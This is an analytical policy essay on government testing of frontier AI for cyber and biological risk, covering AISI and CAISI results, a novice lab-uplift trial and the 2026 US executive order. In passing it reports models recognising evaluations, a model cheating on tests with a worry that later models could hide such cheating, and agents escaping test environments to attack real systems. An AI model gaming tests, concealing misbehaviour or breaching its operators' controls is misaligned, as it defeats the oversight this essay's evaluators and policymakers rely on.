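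Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI ran an AI agent in a sealed environment and found that, despite countermeasures, it could name the institute and infer who was operating it. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation. Like sandbagging, this is a bigger worry for tests of loss of control than for tests of what a malicious user could get from a model. METR found the model's overt cheating mildly reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It said it would worry more if a later model showed far less cheating, which could mean that the model had learned to hide it.

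### Simulated networks and defended ones

Zero Energy had automated protection but no human or AI security team to notice the intruder and respond. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards and a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. The network had no cloud services, although most organisations now depend on them. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, but no logins. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

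Most of those features made the attack easier than it would be in real life. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

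The simulation can also understate the danger. Real networks often have old machines, forgotten accounts and staff who click on links, and Zero Energy had none of these. Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. AISI also tested the models without a human partner, and said that a person steering the model, a bigger budget or better supporting software could all improve the results. A range like this can therefore overstate the danger to a bank with a round-the-clock security team and understate it for a small council.

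Real-world attacks offer a partial check on the test results. According to ITPro, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. This fits the test results only loosely, because victims may have become quicker to suspect AI, and because AISI measures break-ins that AI carries out unaided rather than attacks in which it helps a person. Few other kinds of AI test can be checked against even this much outside evidence.

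### Can an imperfect test still rank models?

Defenders of these tests can concede most of these faults and reply that an imperfect test is still useful for ranking models and tracking trends. If a simulated network is easier to attack than a real one, it is easier for every model, so the error doesn't affect the comparison.

AISI and CAISI both compare models with one another, which doesn't require knowing how much damage a model could do in the world. In July 2026 AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker can't withdraw it.) Also in July 2026, the two institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and concluded that it trailed the leading American closed models. The tests in NIST's *UK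 AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a benchmark in which a model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

The reply holds only if an error affects every model equally, and some of these errors don't. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than its rivals, so whether it ranked above them depended on METR's scoring rule. The token cap lowers recent models' scores more than older ones'. A lag measured on one test may not hold on another: UK AISI found an open model level with Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, but only with the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. A saturated test can't rank the most capable models, which are the ones governments most want to compare.

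The tests are still useful within limits. They can separate models that are far apart, as Zero Energy separated the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol. They also show the direction of change, which AISI found to be the same across models, methods and independent data. They measure the pace of change to within a factor of about two, but are little help in judging which of two close rivals is ahead.

### Biology: written exams and laboratory work

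Biology has plenty of written tests. UK AISI gives models questions that most specialists get wrong. People with doctorates or comparable experience scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. Models later far exceeded the biology baseline and were quickly catching up in chemistry. The human baseline is slightly odd because AISI's examples of comparable experience include several years in biosecurity policy, and a policy expert may never have worked in a laboratory. AISI says that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a doctoral researcher can give.

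The obvious way to find out whether exam results matter is to test whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

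The participants had five tasks, including using a pipette accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and the judges did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered completion of the three central tasks as their main measure in advance.

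Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the main comparison was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

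They therefore ran a further analysis, after seeing the data, that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between participants. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given their model and data, there is a 95% chance that the true effect lies between cutting the success rate by about a quarter and multiplying it by about 2.6. They put the chance of any benefit at about 85%. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

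These results contrast sharply with those of the written tests. The models in the trial came from companies whose systems outperform experts on biology benchmarks, and the team chose them for their scores. Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experts write benchmark questions in expert language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also have lacked the skill to get the most out of the models, although those who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. The models also often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task.

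The trial is not evidence that the biological risk is small, and the researchers say that it should not serve as an estimate of the worst case. Real attempts would be harder in that participants did not have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory. But a determined group could include someone trained and could take longer than eight weeks. The models date from mid-2025, and a trial with models from late 2026 might come out differently. The trial also did not include chemistry, so it does not show how well high scores on chemistry questions predict performance in a laboratory. On the public evidence, the case for tractability is weaker for chemical weapons than for the other two risks.

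The trial both supports and weakens the tractability argument. Researchers measured biological uplift directly, using randomisation, blind judging and a stated margin of error, which is more rigorous than most AI testing. But they also showed that the inexpensive measure evaluators mostly rely on can be high when the real effect is modest or absent.

### Whether results arrive in time

AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, ending on 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model soon afterwards, so the company could have had the findings before the launch. The results became public on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, and the NCSC published advice to British organisations the same day. AISI can only inform other people's choices, and in this case it did so while the information was fresh.

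Measurement may be more useful as early warning. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models in hacking during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that such models lag by 4 to 6 months. Such a warning gives organisations some months to prepare for a capability that no company will then be able to switch off.

Safety incidents can also interrupt testing. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. It could resume most of the work only at the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Models that are better at hacking are more dangerous to test, so such delays are most likely when the results matter most.

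Timing is a bigger problem in biology. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026, by which time the companies had released newer models. Trials in which people have to grow cells are too slow to keep up with new releases, unlike written tests. Testing skills that are used only on a computer partly solves this. In October 2026, for instance, AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information. Such tests are faster because they need no laboratory work, but they cover only a small part of the danger.

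### What different decisions require of a test

Whether the tests are good enough depends on what somebody wants to decide with them.

To warn defenders, the NCSC needs to know the direction of change and its rough pace, and cyber tests show both. Mistakes also do little harm, because organisations would benefit from following Haigh's advice even if every attacker were human. He advised them to patch quickly, cut unnecessary exposure to the internet and rehearse for an attack, and acknowledged that none of this was new.

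A company deciding whether to add safeguards to a model needs good evidence of the minimum the model can do. A saturated test is enough if the model succeeded without cheating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats the whole GPT-5.6 family as "High" risk in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, with safeguards to match. In biology, this decision has to rest on precaution, because a strong exam score and an inconclusive trial leave open a real chance of uplift.

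Releasing a model without safeguards calls for a ceiling, meaning confidence that the model cannot do a given task even with skilled help. Current tests rarely provide one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure at Zero Energy shows only that it failed with one set-up and one budget. The nearest thing to a ceiling in biology is the upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval, 2.62, which applies to novices using models from 2025. The gap matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them if the decision to release them was mistaken.

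*Comparing countries or companies.* Officials who want to know whether Chinese models are catching up need tests hard enough that no model gets close to the top score, equal conditions for every model, and enough attempts. AISI and CAISI can meet those requirements for models that are months apart, but ten attempts per model are too few to compare models from the same month.

A minister dividing a testing budget between cyber-attack and some other harm needs an estimate of how much damage each is likely to do, and none of these tests provides one. AISI says its own trend data does not show how the capabilities will translate against defended, real-world systems.

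## Does a narrow remit win over sceptical governments?

Even without an estimate of damage, ministers may fund tests for weapons and hacking, because colleagues who distrust talk of AI safety will accept them. Defenders of the narrow focus argue more generally that a government ready to close a broad safety institute will keep and listen to one that covers a short list of security threats. The United States is the best place to check this claim. Donald Trump's administration took office dismissing much of the earlier AI safety work as censorship, yet by August 2026 it had its own system for testing the hacking skills of new models.

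### Dean Ball's case for keeping the US institute

On the first day of Trump's second term, in January 2025, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing probationary staff, who are mostly recent hires and easy to remove. Nearly everyone at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, was on probation. The dismissals would have emptied it. They did not happen, but the episode prompted Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, to defend the institute in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*. (Hyperdimensional is his newsletter.)

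Ball shared much of the new administration's dislike of Biden-era policy. He thought the Biden definition of AI safety was "hopelessly broad" because it covered everything from biased algorithms and misinformation to threats to human existence. He argued that this breadth made effective policy impossible and the whole subject polarising. When Google's Gemini generated images of Black American founding fathers and Asian Nazis, critics blamed AI safety policy, and Ball agreed with them.

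But he thought the institute was taking the blame for other people's work. Its staff came mostly from the camp that worries about catastrophe and gives little priority to bias and misinformation. He knew of nothing it had published that he would call "woke", though many people in Washington believed that making AI woke was its job. He wrote that if anyone cared about such causes, it was the parent agency, NIST.

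Ball's positive case is that assessing engineered diseases and large cyber-attacks is "obviously a government function", and that a government that doesn't do it has little point. He answered people who called these dangers science fiction by citing two company documents from the previous month. OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Anthropic had said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter safeguards. Ball argued that anyone who still called the dangers science fiction was implying that both companies were wrong or lying, and owed an explanation. He conceded that technology spreads slowly and that bioterrorism is surprisingly rare, so a dangerous model might not change much at first. The institute had no power to regulate, which removed most of his worries about what it might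 become.

But Ball did not want the narrow focus to last. He complained that evaluations "focus overmuch" on a small set of catastrophic risks, and on mathematics, coding and obscure facts. He imagined a hospital's technology chief choosing an AI system to update health records. The state regulator tells the hospital to do a good job and write a report about it, but can't say what a good job is. Ball thought tests of ordinary tasks like this would give businesses more confidence and let regulators write specific rules. He wanted the institute to supply tools and guidelines for such tests, and perhaps some money, while private organisations wrote most of them. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that focused organisations are more likely to succeed and that existing regulators should handle the tests for each industry.

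### The argument in premises

The political argument for the narrow focus goes a step further than Ball did. It has three premises:

- Sceptical governments object to the contested values in AI safety, such as views about bias and acceptable speech, and not to testing itself.
- Tests for hacking and weapons avoid those values.
- Governments act on results they trust.

The claim that narrow tests avoid contested values is the strongest of these, at least for the content of the tests. People who disagree about what counts as a biased answer can agree that a chatbot shouldn't help a stranger make nerve gas. But officials still have to choose which models to test and what to publish, and those choices can be as political as any other.

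The claim about what sceptics object to is true of only some of them. Others oppose safety policy because it might slow American companies while China catches up. A narrow remit does not address this concern, because waiting a month for a hacking test delays a release as much as waiting a month for a bias test.

A government can keep an institute open while ignoring or suppressing its findings, so the institute's survival alone is weak evidence that a narrow remit works.

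### From the staffing threat to the May 2026 agreements

The timing counts against a simple version of the argument, because the narrower remit can't have saved the staff. The threat to staffing had passed by the time Ball wrote, some months before the Commerce Department shortened the list of risks in June 2025. It had come from a general memo about recent hires, not from a dispute about bias.

A narrow remit may have protected CAISI's work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that observers expected the centre to turn from safety to accelerating AI, but it kept testing models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the testing process dates from the Biden administration. Trump's officials kept the tests but changed the centre's name and stated purpose, which is close to what Ball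 had recommended.

Congress showed some interest too. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo from the science policy non-profit Federation of American Scientists, mentions bipartisan bills in both chambers to give CAISI a basis in law. According to the memo, the centre's rigorous evaluations have earned it credibility in industry and government. The memo recommends a budget of $67 million to $155 million a year, but by November 2026 the centre's budget was still $10 million, so bipartisan support had not brought more money.

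On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre can test the companies' models before and after public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can see what a model can do even when the standard version would refuse. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Officials had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Trump's AI policy.

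Cybersecurity Dive called the arrangement a significant reversal for an administration that had scrapped earlier security reviews as too burdensome. Industry welcomed it. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies could not carry out national security evaluations on their own. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, was more cautious and wanted CAISI to publish what it was testing for, "not just who it's testing with". Instead, the Commerce Department had taken the announcement down by 11 May, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) describes.

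### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump planned a signing on 21 May for an order on testing AI models, and had invited leading AI executives to watch. He called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes the president's explanation that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". His objection was about competition, so a narrow list of risks could not have answered it. A shorter wait seems to have helped.

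Trump signed the executive order twelve days later. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the abandoned draft as nearly identical to the signed version, but *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the government's early access to models had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

Much of the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with defending computer networks. It gave most agencies 30 days to act. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, had to help bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse through which companies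 and agencies find and confirm software flaws and decide which to fix first.

The part on testing gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials. NIST, which runs CAISI, has only a consultative role.

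Developers can then volunteer to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help the government choose the trusted partners that get early access

The 30-day period ends when a model is released to trusted partners, although some news reports counted back from its wider release. Testers could therefore finish well before the public sees the model.

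Trump's order also states that its section on testing does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review interpreted this as a deliberate rejection of the previous administration's approach. For enforcement, the order instead requires the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

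The classified benchmark covers only hacking, so it is narrower than CAISI's own short list of risks, which also includes biology and chemistry. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed the voluntary framework. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the system is any good.

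### How far did Claude Mythos Preview cause the order?

The timing suggests that Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the White House's change of mind. Cybersecurity Dive traces the change to Anthropic's announcement that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws. On 17 April, Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that Trump's chief of staff would discuss the model with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed within three weeks, and the order came four weeks after that. The order's benchmark also measures the one ability that had made Mythos notorious.

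But Mythos can't be the reason the government was able to test models. CAISI had done most or all of its 40 evaluations before the alarm, and its first agreements with companies were already two years old. Mythos more plausibly explains why Trump acted in June 2026 and why he acted on hacking.

Government testers seem to have played a supporting part. AISI's April tests of Mythos were consistent with Anthropic's warning, but Cybersecurity Dive's account starts with Anthropic. This fits poorly with the premise that governments act on results they trust, which suggests that a neutral tester's findings persuade a sceptical government. Here a company raised the alarm about its own product, and the administration was already in dispute with that company.

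Biology offers a rough comparison with hacking. Ball's evidence of danger in early 2025 came mainly from companies' warnings about biological weapons. CAISI's narrow remit covered both biosecurity and hacking, and evaluators could test some of the relevant biological knowledge. Yet more than a year later, Trump ordered a new benchmark for hacking and none for biology. By then, a company had said its model was too dangerous to release because of hacking, but none had said so because of biology. There are other possible explanations, such as that a security agency can test hacking more easily than laboratory skill. Still, the difference is what one would expect if visible scares move governments more than narrow remits do.

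Loss of control is a harder case for the defenders because CAISI's remit doesn't list it. In July 2026 AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into companies' systems. On 16 October the centre, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for what they call a control incident, in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach their operator's controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists measures such as restricting agents' network access, preparing ways to shut them down and bringing in outside auditors. It took an incident, not a narrower remit, for an administration that had removed "safety" from the centre's name to advise companies on how to contain their own models.

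Defenders of the narrow remit reasonably reply that a scare is useful only if somebody is ready to respond. Ball warned that rebuilding the institute would be "an awful lot of trouble". CAISI could sign three companies so soon after the Mythos announcement because it already had staff, methods and model agreements to copy. On this view, the narrow remit keeps a testing body going through the years when ministers aren't interested. The American record supports this claim better than the larger one that a narrow remit wins sceptics over.

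### The centre after the order

The order raised the status of AI testing but not of CAISI, the unit that does it. In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

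The centre also kept losing its leaders. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director in April, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall. A department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, only that it had decided to go in another direction. The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Fall resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would stand in until the department named a successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

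The centre's work continued with less publicity. In the autumn Scale AI, a private company, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the centre to test knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, and that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. So the public can still learn something from the centre's work if a partner releases it.

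This outcome may be an unwanted side effect of the political argument itself. Once officials accept that a risk threatens national security, the security agencies have a stronger claim to it than a small office in a standards body. They also have larger budgets, cleared staff and a habit of keeping results to themselves. The outcome isn't inevitable, since Britain's AISI works closely with the NCSC and still publishes. The Associated Press reported the view that staff who answer informally to the White House might gain prominence and perhaps funding, alongside critics' fear that officials would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry.

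Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes two changes to the order. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, with no outsider in a position to catch mistakes. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors, though government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres are non-profit or university laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work under long-term government contracts. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none.

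Liu accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money, but thinks this is manageable because these laboratories already have secure buildings and qualified staff. Their contracts also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for income. Her proposal does less to make them independent of the government, because the Defense Department would both fund the assessors and oversee the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking.

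Congress could change the arrangement by law. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would introduce independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The article also suggests that officials keep their hacking tests secret but publish a simple measure, such as computing power, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

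### Disfavoured companies and Chinese models

Narrow tests can become political even when every question in them is fair, and a company can't easily contest a threshold it isn't allowed to see. In *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the order a step in the right direction but saw an opening for "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. His reasons were that nobody outside government knows the criteria for a covered model and that officials help decide who gets early access.

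Events soon gave the worry some support. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration told Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, DW reported. The order's bar on licensing did not prevent this because it covers only the section on testing, and the Commerce Department used its separate powers over exports. The department withdrew the controls about three weeks later. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means technology reaching people who shouldn't have it, and the risk of it depends on the company's customers and security as well as on the model's capabilities.

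The administration had other disputes with Anthropic. According to Gizmodo, it had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". But Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, which makes it less likely that the June controls were simply punishment. The two cases show that "voluntary" has a loose meaning when the government can restrict a model by other means.

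A broad institute would have the same problem. Officials could turn a test for biased answers against a company whose chatbot annoyed them, probably more easily than they could a security test. Secrecy is the particular weakness of security tests, whereas critics can argue in public about a questionable measure of bias. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that drug approvals and vehicle safety rules leave published criteria and records for courts and journalists to examine, while the order puts comparable judgements inside an intelligence agency.

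CAISI's work on Chinese models raises the separate question of which results the public gets to see. In NIST's list of the centre's news up to mid-2026, every evaluation since the renaming that names a company is of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Before the renaming, the list shows two joint tests with the UK institute of models that were about to be released. After officials told the centre to stop publishing reviews, it was still allowed to take part in July's published assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

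American politicians value these reports partly because they can use them against Chinese competitors. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. He praised it for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones, and for exposing security flaws, which would help businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The letter is good evidence that a narrow remit can win conservative support. But that support may depend on the findings, and Budd might lose his enthusiasm if CAISI reported that a Chinese model was safer than its American rivals.

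The pattern has an innocent explanation, which is that DeepSeek's models are open-weight, while American companies lend unreleased models to the centre in confidence. The results also have some outside support. AISI jointly produced the Kimi K3 assessment, and its own work the same month included less welcome news for Washington about how quickly open models were catching up. A finding is easier to believe when a second government with different interests endorses it. If CAISI published only comparisons that flattered American companies, sceptics elsewhere would have reason to discount even the accurate ones.

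### The demand for demonstrated risk

CAISI's remit covers "demonstrable" risks, and the word helps to keep sceptics' support. But in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that setting the standard of proof for government action too high leads officials to systematically neglect risks that are hard to study. They compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the disputes over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries asked for more proof to delay regulation. They recommend that governments make seeking evidence their first aim, and they set out 15 regulatory goals for doing so.

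Ball partly agrees. He wanted the state to measure dangers before anyone had settled what to do about them, and he put the burden of proof on the people who dismissed them. The paper's argument is compatible with CAISI's tests, since testing hacking skills is a way of seeking evidence, but it counts against requiring a risk to be "demonstrable" before the centre studies it. If the centre may study only risks that somebody has already shown, a risk that nobody has the tools or access to study will stay off the list, and its absence will look reassuring.

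Loss of control followed something like this path in the United States. It was missing from CAISI's list, and the federal advice on controlling agents came only after the July break-ins. Earlier American testing might not have prevented the break-ins, since they began inside the companies' own test environments. But advice on sealing those environments would have been more useful before July.

The defenders' best answer is that a centre with CAISI's budget can't investigate every conjecture, and that trying would soon make it as broad as its predecessor, whose breadth made it a target. This is a better argument for keeping the list of risks short than for closing it to additions. In a 2025 memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposed testing models for deception and power-seeking, and noted that people who doubt particular stories about AI risk often support better evaluations anyway.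 The October advice is similar evidence, since there is little sign that the centre lost its remaining supporters by working on uncontrolled agents. Sceptics who object to contested values may accept speculative research if it isn't about speech or bias.

### Cooperation between governments that disagree

If security risks are common ground within one country, they might be common ground between countries too. The United States and Britain have kept testing models together, although both countries have changed governments and renamed their institutes. The international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco in 2024 under the Biden administration, has also survived. It was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST now lists it, without "safety", as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and credits it with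 a paper on key practices for measuring AI systems. The EU belongs to the network, although CAISI's duties include resisting burdensome foreign regulation. But the paper is about methods, and agreeing on how to run a test is much easier than agreeing on which dangers to test for.

Governments with deeper differences have signed texts about these risks. At the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, the United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration, which named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The Paris summit in February 2025 covered a broader subject, and the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that China accepted. The contrast fits the defenders' argument, but Trump had replaced Biden between the two meetings, so the change of president could also explain the American refusal. Both the United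 States and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration even though it also mentioned bias, fairness and privacy.

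## Which tests need classified knowledge?

Defenders of the narrow focus think public evaluators should build and run tests for weapons and hacking themselves, rather than pay someone else to do it, because the state knows things about weapons and attackers that companies and universities don't. Their argument relies on comparative advantage, the economic idea that when two groups divide up work, each should take the job for which it gives up less of the other job, even if one group is better at both.

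### An institute and a university divide the work

Suppose a public institute and a university can each build two kinds of test. One checks whether a model helps people make weapons, and the other checks whether users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. In a year, the institute can build 8 weapons tests or 8 dependence tests, and the university can build 2 weapons tests or 6 dependence tests.

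For each weapons test it runs, the institute gives up one dependence test, while the university gives up three. The institute therefore has the comparative advantage in weapons tests and the university has it in dependence tests, although the institute is better at both.

| Division of work | Institute | University | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each splits its year evenly | 4 weapons, 4 dependence | 1 weapons, 3 dependence | 5 weapons, 7 dependence |
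| Each leans towards its comparative advantage | 6 weapons, 2 dependence | 6 dependence | 6 weapons, 8 dependence |

Specialising produces one more test of each kind from the same staff, but the example doesn't show how many tests of each kind the public needs. If it needed 20 dependence tests and one weapons test, the institute should spend most of its year on dependence tests. The gain also depends on the university doing its share. If the university had no money for the work and the institute still specialised, the public would get 6 weapons tests and 2 dependence tests, instead of the 4 of each it would have got from an even split.

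### The argument from what states know

Applied to real evaluators, the argument has three premises:

- Some tests need weapons data, threat intelligence (what agencies learn about attackers and their methods) or staff with security clearance.
- The state has these things and can't share them with most outsiders.
- Other organisations can build the remaining tests about as well as a public institute can.

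If all of this is true, a public institute that spends its time on the other tests is neglecting work that nobody else can do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used similar reasoning to choose what to test. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it explained that it had looked for areas where government expertise adds value, such as national security, and where it would not duplicate other people's work. It also wrote that risk modelling, which means working out how a model's ability could lead to real harm, often requires very sensitive information about the steps involved and the people who might take them. Secret information can therefore matter even when every test question comes from a textbook, because evaluators may need it to choose the right questions. Government expertise was not AISI's only criterion, though, and at the time it was also testing whether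 models manipulate people's beliefs.

AI companies accept much of this. IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, credited the US government with "unique visibility into security threats" and access to classified systems that companies lack. But he credited the companies with knowing how to test and safeguard the models, which supports working together more than leaving the tests to government.

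Few people doubt that the state holds relevant secrets. The dispute is over how many useful tests need them.

### Four ways to develop an evaluation

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for deciding whether a given test needs classified knowledge. The method starts with four ways of developing an evaluation.

| Who develops it | Advantages | Disadvantages |
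|---|---|---|
| A government institute alone | Secure, independent, can use classified information | Expensive; does nothing to help outside evaluators grow |
| An institute with contracted experts | Specialist knowledge, easy oversight, can use classified information | Expensive; takes time to coordinate |
| Outside organisations with grants | More evaluators, repeated studies, room to experiment | Less quality control and public accountability |
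| The AI company | High expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest; less quality control |

The memo then lists eight criteria (nine, according to its abstract) for choosing among the four. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary expertise is, how sensitive the information is, how urgent the test is, and how strong the developer's incentives are to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model the work requires, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works.

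The first step in choosing who develops a test is to work out who is able to. The second is to ask which of those candidates would be fastest and which are independent enough, given how much the harm matters. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the government should also ask whether it could detect a bad test.

Thurnherr and colleagues worked through biological and cyber examples themselves. The nuclear and fraud answers below come from applying their criteria.

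| Evaluation | Knowledge it needs | Best route |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model help design a nuclear weapon? | Weapon design, much of it secret | Government develops it in-house |
| Does a model help people use published biological methods to make a weapon? | Rare expertise, but mostly public information | Grants to outside researchers, perhaps with duties on companies |
| Will a model help with hacking if testers attack its safeguards through ordinary prompts? | Expertise that exists inside and outside government | Grants to outside researchers, perhaps with duties on companies |
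| Does a model help criminals commit fraud on a large scale? | Police and bank records, which are private but rarely secret | Government develops it with contracted experts |

Fraud is the hardest case to decide. Banks and payment companies probably know as much as the police about how frauds work, so a government team would need their help, while the police would want to keep control of their case files. AISI's partnership with the Home Office on criminal misuse covers the police side, but the reason for it is access to private records, not weapons secrets.

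Only the nuclear test clearly has to stay inside government, which counts against the claim that state secrets justify the whole narrow focus. However, the memo by Thurnherr and colleagues isn't neutral evidence. Its contributors include people from Apollo Research and SecureBio, which develop evaluations and might benefit from the grants it recommends. Thurnherr and colleagues also admit that several of their criteria depend on poorly studied questions, such as how large each risk is.

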